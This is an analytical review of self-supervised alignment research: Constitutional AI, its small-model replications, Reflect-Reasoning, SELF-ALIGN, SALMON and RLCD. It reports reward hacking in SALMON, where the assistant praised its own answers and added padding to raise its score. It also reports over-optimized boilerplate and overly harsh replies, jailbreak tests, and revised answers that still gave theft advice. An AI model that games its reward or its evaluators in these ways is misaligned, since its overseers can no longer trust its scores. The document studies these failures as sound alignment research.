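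The researchers scored revisions for harmlessness with a reward model they had trained on human judgments and used here only for measurement. Changing the number of principles made no significant difference to these scores. The model may already have had a general idea of harm that any one of the principles could bring out, or the principles may have been so similar that adding more had little effect. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to test conflicting principles or a revision request that did not mention harm. A later experiment with a one-sentence constitution is a more direct test.

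Second, the researchers read samples from the largest model and found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. Even one of the exemplars has a faulty critique, which states that arson "should be condoned", presumably a slip for "condemned".

Bai and colleagues then skipped the critique and asked for a revision directly. Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first, according to the reward model's scores. Critiques made no noticeable difference for large models, though scores with them were always slightly higher. The researchers kept the critiques in their main experiments because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. But if a model revises just as well without a critique, the critique may not show why the model made the changes it did.

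So a large model could follow an instruction to remove harmful content and produce an acceptable answer without first writing out what was wrong. Whatever it used to recognize the harm was already in its weights or in the prompt, and the experiment does not show where that came from. The model that wrote the revisions had been trained with RLHF for helpfulness, and the people who judged helpfulness may have rewarded decency too. Its prompt also contained the exemplars.

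The second stage is better evidence for the role of pretraining, since its feedback model was usually a plain pretrained model prompted with a few examples. Bai and colleagues also tested such models on 438 pairs of answers, most of them chosen to test helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. With step-by-step reasoning, the largest model approached the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Anthropic's researchers had written and ranked the pairs, so the test measures agreement with their judgments.

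The pretrained model's standard therefore resembled the researchers' and crowdworkers' on the cases they tried, but nobody knew where it would differ. Bai and colleagues call the way pretraining generalizes "something of a black box" and warn that its correlations might have unforeseen consequences.

### Harsh replies and boilerplate

When reinforcement learning went on too long, the models became overly harsh with people who asked harmful questions, or gave nearly all of them the same reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly rejected the idea, then added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

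One critique request mentioned a "sensitive friend or therapist", and several comparison principles favored friendly or thoughtful answers, but no principle called for telling users that they are valued. The reward model evidently gave high scores to reassurance whether or not it suited the question, so the model learned to overuse it in training. This is over-optimization, here with labels from an AI instead of people.

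Bai and colleagues tried several remedies. They reworded some principles, for example by telling the feedback model to avoid answers that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". They also drew from all 16 principles when making labels instead of using one throughout, which made the reward model more robust. An answer that exploits the wording of one principle is less likely to be preferred under the others.

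The third remedy was to limit the feedback model's confidence. When the model reasoned before choosing, it usually settled on one answer, so its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues restricted them to between 20% and 80%, which helped slightly, and then to between 40% and 60%, which helped more.

The formula from the first section shows how strong this limit is. A label of 99% corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.99 / 0.01), or about 4.6, which at β = 1 would multiply the odds of the preferred answer over the other by 99. A label of 60% corresponds to a difference of about 0.41, which multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The judge's label still determines which answer gets the higher reward, but the starting model's own tendencies have much more influence on the final odds. The limit applies to single labels, but a reward model trained on many of them can still learn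 larger differences between answers that were never compared directly.

Bai and colleagues judged these remedies by reading answers and did not count how often the boilerplate appeared. Their published samples still contain some of it. When asked "Can you trust Asians?", the final model urged the user to learn about racism to become "an equal opportunity employer", though the user had not mentioned employing anyone, and suggested therapy. The rewording is also a form of human feedback, because people read the model's answers, disliked some of them and changed the specification. The few sentences they changed served the same purpose as new preference labels in RLHF.

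### What broke on small open models

Other developers have repeated the method on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, usually with changes that require less computation. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) used Anthropic's principles and Mistral 7B. It dropped the AI comparisons and treated each revised answer as better than the original. It then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not need a separate reward model.

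On ten red-team prompts, the resulting model answered safely every time, while a model without the constitutional data did so five times. When a well-known jailbreak was added to the prompts, the first model answered safely five times and the second once. The developers found no significant loss of helpfulness. But the model sometimes failed to identify that an answer violated a principle, and its revisions could begin with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response". The developers had to write new exemplars to prevent this.

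They also reworded two principles to ask for sarcasm and "a bit of humor", with matching exemplars. Some of the humorous answers were in the voice of a Texas cowboy, though neither principle mentioned one. One answer only partly refused, telling a would-be thief that it is better to rob a convenience store at night, when fewer people are around, before recommending a legal alternative.

*Contextual Constitutional AI*, a small project on a later version of the same Mistral model, describes a failure caused by drawing principles at random. The model had explained how to steal an iPhone from an Apple store, and the program drew a principle about misogyny. The model's critique suggested that the word "distraction" might imply using a woman to draw attention away, but admitted that this was far-fetched. The revision avoided any hint of gender bias but kept the plan for the theft, so training on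 it would teach the model to help with theft.

In this case the model judged the answer by the literal wording of the principle it was given. It did not use an idea of harm learned in pretraining, though it could list "harmful, unethical, illegal" when asked directly what was wrong with the answer. The project then used such lists to choose relevant principles, but this did not help. A model trained only on answers with a recognized problem resisted the jailbreak on four of ten prompts, while one trained with random principles resisted on all ten. The selection discarded about 60% of a small dataset, and one person graded the answers, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the relevance of the principles matters.

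Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested critique and revision without any training. They took four finished assistants and suppressed their refusals by removing a single direction from each model's internal activations. They gave each model 90 harmful prompts and asked it to critique and revise its answers. The two models based on Llama improved the most. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often failed to notice the harm, and some critiques suggested changes that would have made a harmful answer more effective. The ordinary Llama model often noticed the problem but responded by adding a warning and leaving the harmful content in place.

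All four models still scored fairly well on multiple-choice questions about safety, so they had kept much of their knowledge. The form of the question made a large difference. After its refusals were removed, Qwen-2.5 almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong, yet it could pick out harmful situations from a list. Removing refusals also damaged Qwen's general abilities more than Llama's, so the differences between models may reflect that procedure as much as the models themselves. But the results do show that a model can recognize harm in one format and miss it in its own answers.

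The most thorough replication made the model more resistant to attacks but less helpful. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, trained Llama 3-8B to follow instructions, had it revise its own answers to harmful prompts, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the revisions. GPT-4o then chose between pairs of the model's answers, and Zhang trained the model on about 5,000 of these choices using DPO. The attack success rate on a set of harmful prompts fell from 71% to 42%. The score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in two-turn conversations, fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10, mostly because answers in the second turn got worse.

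The final model also began to repeat itself, thanking the user and wishing them a great day with a smiley again and again. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the model's own revisions, which it had learned to imitate during fine-tuning. Nobody had checked the revisions for repetition, and neither the principles nor the judge's instructions mentioned it. Zhang suggests that larger models can avoid the problem, but did not test one.

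In a follow-up, Zhang's *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering* used GPT-4o-mini to remove repetition, emojis and broken endings, first from the revisions and then from the pairs of answers. GPT-4o-mini was told not to change whether an answer refused or complied. The method had begun as self-improvement, but it now relied on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o for judgment and GPT-4o-mini for quality control. Training ran smoothly, and the model's agreement with GPT-4o's choices rose from 32% to 68%. Zhang had not yet measured how often the new model repeats itself, how safe it is or how helpful it is, so the smooth training curves are the only evidence that the cleaning worked.

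### Training a model to apply new principles

Constitutional AI builds a fixed set of principles into a model, so a developer who wants different ones has to retrain it. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model to critique and revise its own answers using principles that the user or developer lists in the prompt. The model writes a draft, decides whether to keep it, and if not, writes a critique and a new answer, all in one continuous output.

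Training has two phases. In the first, the model being trained writes a draft under 8 to 15 principles drawn from a pool of 125, which the researchers took from collections of people's stated wishes for AI. GPT-4.1 then writes the decision, the critique and any revision. The model learns to imitate the complete trace. The researchers adjust the mix so that two-thirds of the traces contain a revision.

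The second phase uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A judge model compares the draft with the untrained model's answer, and the revision with the draft. Without the first comparison, the model could earn reward by writing bad drafts and then improving them. The score also includes a ranking of the final answers, a format check and a small length penalty.

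Bell and colleagues trained five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 16 principles kept out of training. Claude Opus 4.8 judged which answers followed the principles better. The trained models won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with their untrained versions when both received the same principles. They won 66.8% to 86.9% when the untrained versions also received explicit prompts to critique and revise. The trained models usually won on medical and financial principles too, though by smaller margins in finance.

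The researchers checked these verdicts with 162 human annotators. Across the general, medical and financial tests, the majority of annotators preferred the trained model in 85% of cases, and Claude preferred it in 91%. In the harder comparison, against models prompted to critique and revise, Claude agreed with the human majority in only 61% of cases on the unseen general principles. People still preferred the trained model in about three-quarters of those cases.

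Some of the gain comes from revising more often. On these deliberately difficult prompts, the trained models revised over 90% of their drafts, and Qwen revised every one. When Bell and colleagues counted only cases where both the trained and prompted versions revised, the smaller Olmo model's win rate fell from 66.8% to 55%, which is not clearly better than chance. The Tulu model's fell only from 86.9% to 82.9%. The trained models' final answers were also about twice as long on average as the prompted models'. When the trained model's answer was the same length or shorter, Tulu still won 76% of the time, but Olmo won 45%.

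On the smaller Olmo model, Bell and colleagues' method also won 77% of comparisons against a version of Constitutional AI on the unseen principles. Their version of Constitutional AI used one round of critique instead of four, and DPO instead of a reward model. They also trained it on a fixed set of principles and tested it on others, which is the situation Reflect-Reasoning was designed for.

To find out how much the judge contributed, the researchers replaced it with the Tulu model's own starting checkpoint. The table gives win rates on unseen principles.

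| Version of Tulu | Against the untrained model | Against the untrained model prompted to critique and revise |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 78.2% | 64.4% |
| Both phases, starting checkpoint as judge | 89.2% | 79.7% |
| Both phases, stronger judge | 94.7% | 86.9% |

The starting checkpoint's judgments therefore added 11 and 15 percentage points to what imitation had achieved. Bell and colleagues suggest that a model may be better at judging whether an answer follows a principle than at writing an answer that follows it. A model may also favor answers like its own when it acts as a judge. This problem grows when a model grades itself over repeated rounds, but here Claude did the final scoring.

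This variant is still only partly self-supervised. It starts from the traces that GPT-4.1 helped write, and after the first phase alone, the model beat the untrained model in 78% of comparisons. The starting checkpoint is also not a pretrained model in the sense used here, because it had already learned from examples of good answers. Bell and colleagues describe the method as free of human-annotated training data. This is true of the preference labels, but the principles came from people, and many of the prompts came from earlier red-teaming.

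The experiments also show a limit on what written principles can change. When Bell and colleagues used a constitution to instruct the models to be harmful, both the trained and the untrained models complied with harmful requests less than 1% of the time, because their earlier safety training outweighed the text in the prompt. This resistance is reassuring when the text is malicious, but it could also hinder a developer who has a legitimate reason to depart from a model's existing standard.

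## Training a base model on its own answers: SELF-ALIGN and SALMON

Constitutional AI starts from a helpful assistant, which Anthropic trained with human feedback. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) tried to do without such an assistant. Their method, SELF-ALIGN, turned Meta's pretrained model LLaMA-65B into an assistant called Dromedary by training it on its own answers. They report that the method needed fewer than 300 lines of text from humans.

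### Generating the questions

Sun and colleagues first used Self-Instruct, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, to generate questions for the model to answer. The procedure starts with a pool of 175 tasks written by people. The model proposes new tasks, a program discards the poor or repetitive ones and adds the rest to the pool, and the cycle repeats. This produced 267,597 prompts.

The researchers also wanted questions that a language model cannot answer or is likely to get wrong. They wrote 20 examples, each with a type, a topic and a question. The question for the type "real-time information" was about the weather in New York. LLaMA generated new topics for each type and then questions about them, which added 99,121 prompts. These mostly test the limits of the model's knowledge, although Sun and colleagues call the method red-teaming. None of the 20 examples is a request for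 help with anything harmful. The closest is a question about what to do on seeing someone steal from a store.

### Answering with the principles in view

LLaMA answered each question after a prompt of about 1,800 tokens, which contained 16 principles and five examples. The researchers brainstormed the principles, borrowing from Constitutional AI and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. One principle is that the assistant should discourage illegal, immoral or harmful activity. Most of the others concern knowledge and competence. For example, the assistant should admit ignorance, reason step by step, or recite what Wikipedia has on a subject.

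In one exemplar, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025. The assistant begins with "internal thoughts", where it notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and concludes that it should follow rules 3 (helpful), 7 (candor) and 12 (dated knowledge). It then tells the user that it cannot predict the answer, says that Joe Biden was president when its knowledge ended, and recommends checking a current source. People wrote the whole exemplar, including the thoughts. When a new question follows the exemplars, LLaMA continues the pattern by listing the rules that apply and then answering.

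In SELF-ALIGN, the model chooses which principles to apply before it answers, whereas Constitutional AI draws one at random after the model has answered. The drawback is that all 16 principles have to fit in the prompt. After filtering out low-quality answers, Sun and colleagues had answers to 258,878 questions, about 71% of those they had generated.

### Taking the prompt away

They then fine-tuned the original LLaMA on these pairs without the principles, the exemplars or the internal thoughts. This is context distillation. Training raises the probability of each recorded answer given the question alone. Because the answers came from the prompted model, the new model's probabilities move toward

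P(answer | question) = sum over all possible thoughts of P(thoughts, answer | principles, exemplars, question)

where the right-hand side refers to the prompted LLaMA. (Filtering and the sampling settings shift this target somewhat.) The new model therefore learns what the prompted model tends to answer, averaged over the rules it might have chosen, but it gets no practice in choosing rules.

Sun and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model did better on alignment benchmarks than LLaMA with the full prompt. Perfect imitation of the prompted model would only have matched its scores. They suggest that training directly on good answers generalizes better, though the filtering may also have helped.

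This model's answers were often too short, and it sometimes recited Wikipedia without addressing the question. In the last stage, the researchers gave it a prompt that called it "Dromedary (extensive)" and described it as a specialist in long, detailed answers. They then trained the original LLaMA on 358,777 of these answers to produce the final Dromedary, so both rounds of training taught a model to imitate a prompted one.

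### Counting the human input

| Input | Amount | In the researchers' count? |
|---|---|---|
| Seed tasks for Self-Instruct | 175 | Yes |
| Seed questions for the hard topics | 20 | Yes |
| Principles | 16 | Yes |
| Exemplars | 5 conversations | Yes |
| Question-and-answer pairs about the assistant's identity | 910 | No |
| Prompts for generating questions, introducing the assistant and lengthening its answers | Several paragraphs | No |

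The items they counted add up to 216. That total excludes 910 identity pairs, adapted from the Vicuna chatbot project, that teach the model to state its name and origin. These pairs probably have little effect on how it handles other questions, but they are curated examples of desired answers, and they outnumber the counted items four to one. The prompt for longer answers also includes a sample self-introduction in which the assistant promises to redirect users who make harmful requests.

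### What the exemplars taught

None of the five exemplars contains a harmful request, and no principle specifies how a refusal should sound. Dromedary's refusals follow a form it learned from the exemplars about the president and the weather, which admit ignorance with a statement of inability, a "however" and a numbered list. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, Dromedary replied that "as an AI language model" it was unable to provide this information. It continued with "However, I can offer the following advice" and a numbered list, whose first point was that stealing is a crime.

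Dromedary picked up a grammatical mistake from one of the exemplars, in which the assistant recommends that the user "check your local weather forecast" on a website, "or by watching the news". When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, Dromedary recommended that the user "check your local library for books on meditation", "or by searching for meditation on the internet". It did not point out the question's false premise, although one of the principles requires it to assess first whether a question is valid.

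The same form could also produce a bad answer to a sensitive question. When asked "Can you trust Asians?", Dromedary said it could not give a definitive answer and then listed survey figures on American attitudes toward Asians. A person would more likely have rejected the premise.

So the format and tone of a refusal seem to have come from the exemplars, and the instruction to discourage harm from a principle. The judgment that theft was harmful and the reasons against it had to come from LLaMA. This is an inference from the wording of a few published answers. Sun and colleagues did not test the principles or the exemplars alone, and they left experiments on removing individual principles to future work.

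### Dromedary's results and failures

Two tests compare Dromedary with the model it came from. TruthfulQA consists of questions designed to draw out false answers. HHH Eval measures whether the model picks the more helpful, honest or harmless answer in each of about 200 pairs.

| Test | LLaMA-65B | Dromedary before the last stage | Final Dromedary |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: truthful | 57% | 74% | 72% |
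| TruthfulQA: truthful and informative | 53% | 57% | 61% |
| HHH Eval: harmless | 71% | 91% | 91% |
| HHH Eval: helpful | 83% | 86% | 85% |
| HHH Eval: honest | 72% | 74% | 74% |

Much of the gain in truthfulness came from answers that were true but uninformative. Their share rose from 4% to 17% before the last stage reduced it to 11%. On HHH Eval, nearly all the improvement was in harmlessness. Each category has only about 50 pairs, so a 20-point gain represents about ten pairs.

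Dromedary also scored 69% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, higher than GPT-4. But Sun and colleagues asked Dromedary whether each option was true or false, and took GPT-4's result from OpenAI, so the two scores may not be comparable. When GPT-4 judged written answers, Dromedary beat OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 but lost to ChatGPT and to Vicuna, a LLaMA-based model trained on ChatGPT conversations. Dromedary's prompt included two extra example conversations for this test. The researchers did not run a human evaluation.

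The SELF-ALIGN paper reports several weaknesses. Training the model to give longer answers lowered some of its multiple-choice scores, which the paper calls a "verbose tax". The model's knowledge is limited to LLaMA's, its principles cannot cover every situation, and it sometimes breaks them by inventing facts.

Dromedary's two published failures came on questions almost the same as ones in its exemplars. Asked about today's weather in New York, it recited facts about the city's population and area. Asked "Who is Zhiqing Sun?", it invented a computer science professor born in 1966, although the assistant in one exemplar answers the same question by admitting it doesn't know. Both replies begin with "Here is what I know about", a phrase from the exemplar in which the assistant recites Wikipedia on alpacas. Dromedary had apparently learned the format for reciting facts without reliably learning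 when to use it.

### SALMON: a reward model that reads principles

SELF-ALIGN trains a model only by imitation, so the model never learns from comparing a better answer with a worse one. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) added reinforcement learning. Its new assistant, Dromedary-2, started from LLaMA-2-70B and a revised SELF-ALIGN prompt with 17 principles and six exemplars. The practice questions now came from existing collections instead of the model itself, and 90,000 of the 150,000 were from ShareGPT, where users post their ChatGPT conversations.

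The sixth exemplar, taken from Vicuna's code, answers a request for birthday party ideas with an introduction, a numbered list and a closing remark. With the revised prompt, the researchers could drop the separate training stage for longer answers. This suggests that a few exemplars can convey much of a response style, though the newer base model may also have contributed.

Besides the question and the answer, SALMON's reward model receives a list of principles, so people can change what it rewards without retraining it. Its training data have to teach it to use that list. Sun and colleagues made them as follows:

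1. The SELF-ALIGN model writes two answers, A and B, to each of about 9,800 questions.
2. The same model compares the answers under each of ten principles, such as "Concise" or "Ethical". The score is log P(A) − log P(B), averaged over both orders of presentation.
3. For each training example, the program draws several principles at random and replaces some with their opposites. The opposite of "Concise" asks for an answer that avoids addressing the task.
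4. The principle with the largest difference between the two answers decides which one the reward model should prefer.

In the researchers' example, the program draws Concise, Ethical and Specific. Answer A scores 2, 3 and 6 on them, and answer B scores 1, 5 and 5. A leads by one point on Concise and Specific, while B leads by two on Ethical, so B would normally win. But the program has negated Ethical here, so the two-point difference counts in favor of A, and A wins. The same pair of answers can therefore appear with opposite labels, and the reward model can predict both labels correctly only by using the principles.

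### The human preferences behind a count of zero

Sun and colleagues list Dromedary-2 as using no preference annotations, compared with about 1.4 million for Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat. For Dromedary-2, this means only that they collected no new preference labels. Before training its reward model on synthetic labels, they trained it on 320,000 comparisons from existing datasets. Half came from HH-RLHF, human preferences that Anthropic had collected to train its earlier RLHF assistant. The other half came from SHP, which the researchers call synthetic, although the initials stand for Stanford Human Preferences.

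The older labels probably mattered a lot. The table shows the share of pairs on which each judge agreed with the human labels in HH-RLHF's test sets. For the last column, the researchers added a sentence praising the answer as helpful, accurate and safe.

| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Helpfulness with self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on existing preferences only | 71.8% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
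| SALMON reward model, helpfulness principles | 72.1% | 64.1% | 17.3% |
| SALMON reward model, harmlessness principles | 59.2% | 71.2% | 15.0% |
| SALMON reward model, principles against reward hacking | 69.8% | 66.9% | 89.8% |
| SELF-ALIGN model, asked for the more harmless answer | 67.2% | 54.3% | 19.1% |

Training on the synthetic labels raised the best accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of the first two tests, but it made it possible to shift the reward model toward helpfulness or harmlessness by changing the principles. The SELF-ALIGN model, which supplied the synthetic labels, did little better than chance on harmlessness when asked directly. SALMON's labeling procedure is more elaborate than one direct question, so its labels may have been more accurate. Even so, much of the reward model's ability to recognize harm seems to have come from Anthropic's crowdworkers. A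 version trained without the existing preferences would have settled the question, but Sun and colleagues don't report one.

### Adding principles to stop reward hacking

During reinforcement learning, the reward model received three principles for each question, drawn from a list of 14. The program chose the principle about consistent reasoning more often for reasoning problems, and the one about ethics more often for red-team prompts.

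In early runs, the assistant learned three habits that raised its score without improving its answers, a form of over-optimization called reward hacking. It gave general advice instead of a concrete solution, praised its own answer, and added unnecessary teaching, such as extra examples after solving a math problem. Developers using RLHF usually respond to reward hacking by collecting new human comparisons of the latest model's answers, which Anthropic and Meta had done weekly. Sun and colleagues instead wrote one new principle against each habit, added these to the reward model's input, and kept using the same reward model.

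The last column of the table shows how well this worked for self-praise. Accuracy fell far below 50%, so the researchers evidently added the praise to the worse answer in each pair. The praise misled the SALMON reward model more than the one trained only on existing preferences. The SALMON model had learned to look for answers that satisfy its principles, and the praise is a claim that the answer does. With principles such as "The AI should avoid commenting its own response", its accuracy rose to 89.8%. This is higher than the 69.8% on the unaltered pairs because the praise now marks the worse answer. The new principles stopped self-praise from working, but the figure is little evidence of how well the reward model judges anything else.

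People still had to read the outputs, notice the habits and describe them. The researchers also added two rewards that involve no principle. One is a bonus for answering in the user's language. The other is based on length and equals the number of tokens divided by 1,024, multiplied by 5 for general questions and by −2 for reasoning problems. An extra 512 tokens in a general answer earns 2.5 points. If the researchers did not rescale the reward model's scores, a gap of that size between two answers means that a predicted 92% of judges would prefer the higher-scoring one. The researchers justified the length bonus by pointing out that users and well-aligned assistants tend to prefer longer answers. "Concise" was one of the ten principles used to make the training labels, but it is missing from the 14 used in reinforcement learning.

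On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, Dromedary-2 scored 7.37 and LLaMA-2-Chat scored 6.88. Dromedary-2 had already reached 6.91 before reinforcement learning, and some of the later gain may come from the length bonus, since model judges tend to favor long answers. On AlpacaEval, also judged by GPT-4, LLaMA-2-Chat won 92.7% of comparisons with Text-Davinci-003 and Dromedary-2 won 88.3%. The researchers again left human evaluation to future work and reported that Dromedary-2 still invented facts and made reasoning errors.

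A smaller experiment applied SALMON directly to the pretrained LLaMA-2-70B. Principles about harmlessness raised its harmlessness score on HHH Eval from 91% to 93%, a difference of about one question. Before any alignment training, this model scored 86% on the whole test, compared with 83% for Dromedary after SELF-ALIGN. Switching to a newer pretrained model therefore raised this score at least as much as applying the entire SELF-ALIGN procedure to the older one.

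### What later reward models kept

Both systems are now of historical interest, but giving the reward model its criteria as input has become common. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) name SALMON as a forerunner and note that nobody outside the project could test its reward model on new principles, because the weights and training data were not public. They wrote 200 principles, built a test from 50 of them, and found that existing reward models adapted poorly. Many newer systems use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular task. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion, so every criterion counts, whereas SALMON's training labels depended only on the criterion with the largest difference in scores. *AdaPRA* (2026) lets the judge revise the rubrics it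 receives.

Developers have also found reasons to check criteria that a model writes for itself. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), a model's judgments barely improved with self-generated principles but clearly improved with principles selected because they led to the known correct verdict. To remove criteria that merely reflect the model's prior, *CDRRM* (2026) likewise keeps a generated rubric only if a model using it reproduces the existing preference label, so the method again relies on such labels.

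## Contrasting good and bad prompts: RLCD and SAMI

Constitutional AI and SALMON both get preference labels by having a model write two answers to the same prompt and then asking a model which is better. When the answers are about equally good, the label is mostly noise. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), short for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, avoids this by using one prompt that asks for a good answer and another that asks for a bad one. It labels the answer from the good prompt as the better one, so it needs no judge. The bad prompt resembles the one in self-debiasing, but RLCD uses it only to make training data.

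### Labeling answers without reading them

RLCD starts with a pretrained model and a conversation that ends where the assistant should reply. It makes two copies of the conversation, changing the final "Assistant:" to "Assistant (harmless response):" in the first and "Assistant (harmful response):" in the second. The model continues both, and RLCD labels the first answer as better. These pairs then replace human preference labels in ordinary RLHF.

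The program marks any earlier assistant turns in the conversation with the opposite description, so the harmless answer follows turns marked as harmful, and vice versa. This makes the two answers differ more.

In one published example, a user has asked how to ruin someone's reputation and wants to make a damaging claim about them. When LLaMA-7B, Meta's small pretrained model, wrote two answers to the same prompt, both helped the user. One suggested a tweet and the other a vaguer accusation. When LLaMA compared the two, it assigned the second a 58% chance of being better. With RLCD's contrasting prompts, one answer began "That's a bad idea for multiple reasons" and the other began "By all means, please do".

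The labels are still sometimes wrong. When a user asked how to vandalize a mailbox, the answer labeled good began "OK then. The correct sequence of events follows", while the one labeled bad mistakenly gave directions for an email program. RLCD relies on the good prompt producing the better answer on average.

### Why the prompts should differ in few words

Yang and colleagues require that the good prompt be more likely than the bad one to produce the desired behavior, and that the two otherwise be worded as similarly as possible. They recommend focusing more on the similarity, because the method amplifies even small hints.

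A short calculation shows why. Suppose a reward model perfectly fits the answers from one pair of prompts. Given answers A and B, it has to predict which came from the good prompt. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that it was A are

[P(A | good prompt) / P(A | bad prompt)] ÷ [P(B | good prompt) / P(B | bad prompt)]

The difference between two rewards is the logarithm of these odds, so apart from a constant,

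reward(answer) = log P(answer | good prompt) − log P(answer | bad prompt)

This is the logarithm of the ratio that GeDi uses, with prompts in place of its "clean" and "dirty" codes. It rewards anything more common after the good prompt, whether or not anyone intended it. If "Sorry" opens 10% of the answers to the good prompt and 1% of those to the bad one, that opening adds log 10 (about 2.3) to the reward, other things being equal. At β = 1, reinforcement learning would multiply the odds of the opening by ten.

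For harmlessness, Yang and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of descriptions to match the 16 principles that Constitutional AI uses for comparisons. Several of those principles ask for politeness. When the descriptions mentioned politeness too, the model quickly learned to begin most answers with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so they removed many of these mentions. Bai and colleagues had similarly reworded principles to reduce boilerplate.

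Their final list still contains uneven pairs, such as "innocent" with "prejudiced" and "ethical" with "toxic". But even perfectly matched pairs can produce poor responses. In a separate experiment, the researchers used four pairs that concerned only harm, such as "harmless response" and "harmful response", and the resulting model often gave answers that had nothing to do with the conversation. Irrelevant answers to a toxic exchange are usually harmless, so they satisfied the prompts, which did not cover relevance.

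### The experiment on LLaMA

Yang and colleagues tested RLCD on three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and writing story outlines. The first two each used just over 40,000 conversations from the data Anthropic had collected for its earlier assistant. The third used 40,000 story premises from the internet. They needed only one pair of descriptions for helpfulness and three for outlines. None of the prompts contained examples.

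They compared RLCD with their own version of RLAIF and with context distillation on RLCD's good answers alone. They always trained LLaMA-7B, but ran each method twice, once with training data generated by LLaMA-7B and once with data generated by LLaMA-30B.

For each comparison, people rated 200 pairs of answers on an eight-point scale. The two methods' scores add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie. GPT-4 chose between the answers in 1,000 pairs. The table gives RLCD's average human score and, in parentheses, how often GPT-4 chose RLCD's answer.

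| RLCD compared with | Model producing the data | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 7B | 5.62 (84.8%) | 5.88 (85.4%) | 5.97 (78.5%) |
| Context distillation | 7B | 4.51 (69.7%) | 5.73 (89.5%) | 5.67 (71.8%) |
| RLAIF | 30B | 4.71 (60.3%) | 4.51 (47.8%) | 4.76 (35.9%) |
| Context distillation | 30B | 4.80 (64.5%) | 5.72 (74.9%) | 5.78 (62.2%) |

RLCD clearly beat RLAIF when the small model produced the data. When the larger model produced it, human raters saw little difference between the methods, but GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's outlines. That preference is weak evidence, because GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on only 59% of those outline comparisons.

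Comparing RLCD with context distillation, which imitates only the good answers, shows how much the bad answers contributed. At 7B, people rated the two methods almost exactly equal on harmlessness, so imitating the good answers was enough. The bad answers made a much larger difference to helpfulness.

Length may account for some of that difference. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the context-distilled model replied "The light bulb." RLCD's model wrote more than 100 words and wrongly credited Edison with the video camera. A model probably writes more when the prompt asks for a helpful response than when it asks for an unhelpful one. If so, the reward model learns to favor length even though the wording of the two prompts matches.

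### Producing a contrast and recognizing one

The researchers then tested the reward models on 2,000 pairs of answers that people had labeled for Anthropic. The table shows how often each reward model's choice matched the human label. The size again refers to the model that produced the training data.

| Source of the reward model's training labels | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, 7B | 35.6% | 60.6% |
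| RLCD, 7B | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| RLAIF, 30B | 45.7% | 66.2% |
| RLCD, 30B | 55.9% | 66.7% |

On harmlessness, RLCD's reward model agreed with people 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. RLAIF's 35.6% is stranger, because a judge that could not tell the answers apart would score about 50%. LLaMA-7B also seemed to favor whichever answer came second, but that would only add noise. For it to be wrong almost two times out of three, its judgments must have tracked a real difference between the answers, but in the wrong direction. Reversing all the RLAIF reward model's choices would have raised its agreement with people to 64.4%, well above RLCD's, but nobody would have known to do so without human labels.

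Yang and colleagues suggest two causes. First, when asked which answer is "less harmful", a small model may react to "harmful" and ignore "less". Second, the instructions, taken from Constitutional AI, also call for some helpfulness, and a more helpful answer to a bad request is often more harmful. Anthropic's labels may have made this conflict worse, since its crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers.

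RLCD can use the same crude reaction to a word. After the words "harmful response", the model only has to continue with text that fits the description, which is close to what it did in pretraining. To act as a judge, it has to read two answers, apply an instruction to both and give the result as a letter. LLaMA-7B was evidently much better at continuing the text than at judging.

A further experiment tested this more directly by keeping RLCD's pairs of answers but replacing the automatic labels with LLaMA's own judgments. At 7B, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the automatic labels in 86% of comparisons, on both harmlessness and helpfulness. At 30B, it preferred that model in only 55% of comparisons on harmlessness, 47% on helpfulness and 36% on outlines. So by 30 billion parameters, producing a contrast had lost most of its advantage over recognizing one. This fits the finding by Schick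 and colleagues that the smallest GPT-2 could not diagnose its own outputs while larger models could. It is also compatible with Bell and colleagues' more recent suggestion that models may judge better than they write, since that work used models already trained as assistants.

RLAIF's poor score also depended on the lack of exemplars. When Yang and colleagues added the exemplars from Constitutional AI, agreement on harmlessness rose to 40.6% at 7B and 57.0% at 30B, slightly above RLCD's 55.9%. Bai and colleagues had also found that a judge needed exemplars and well over 10 billion parameters to beat chance on harmlessness. The 35.6% therefore reflects a small pretrained model judging without exemplars. Yang and colleagues did not test RLCD on a model larger than LLaMA-30B, and they warn that different prompts could change the results.

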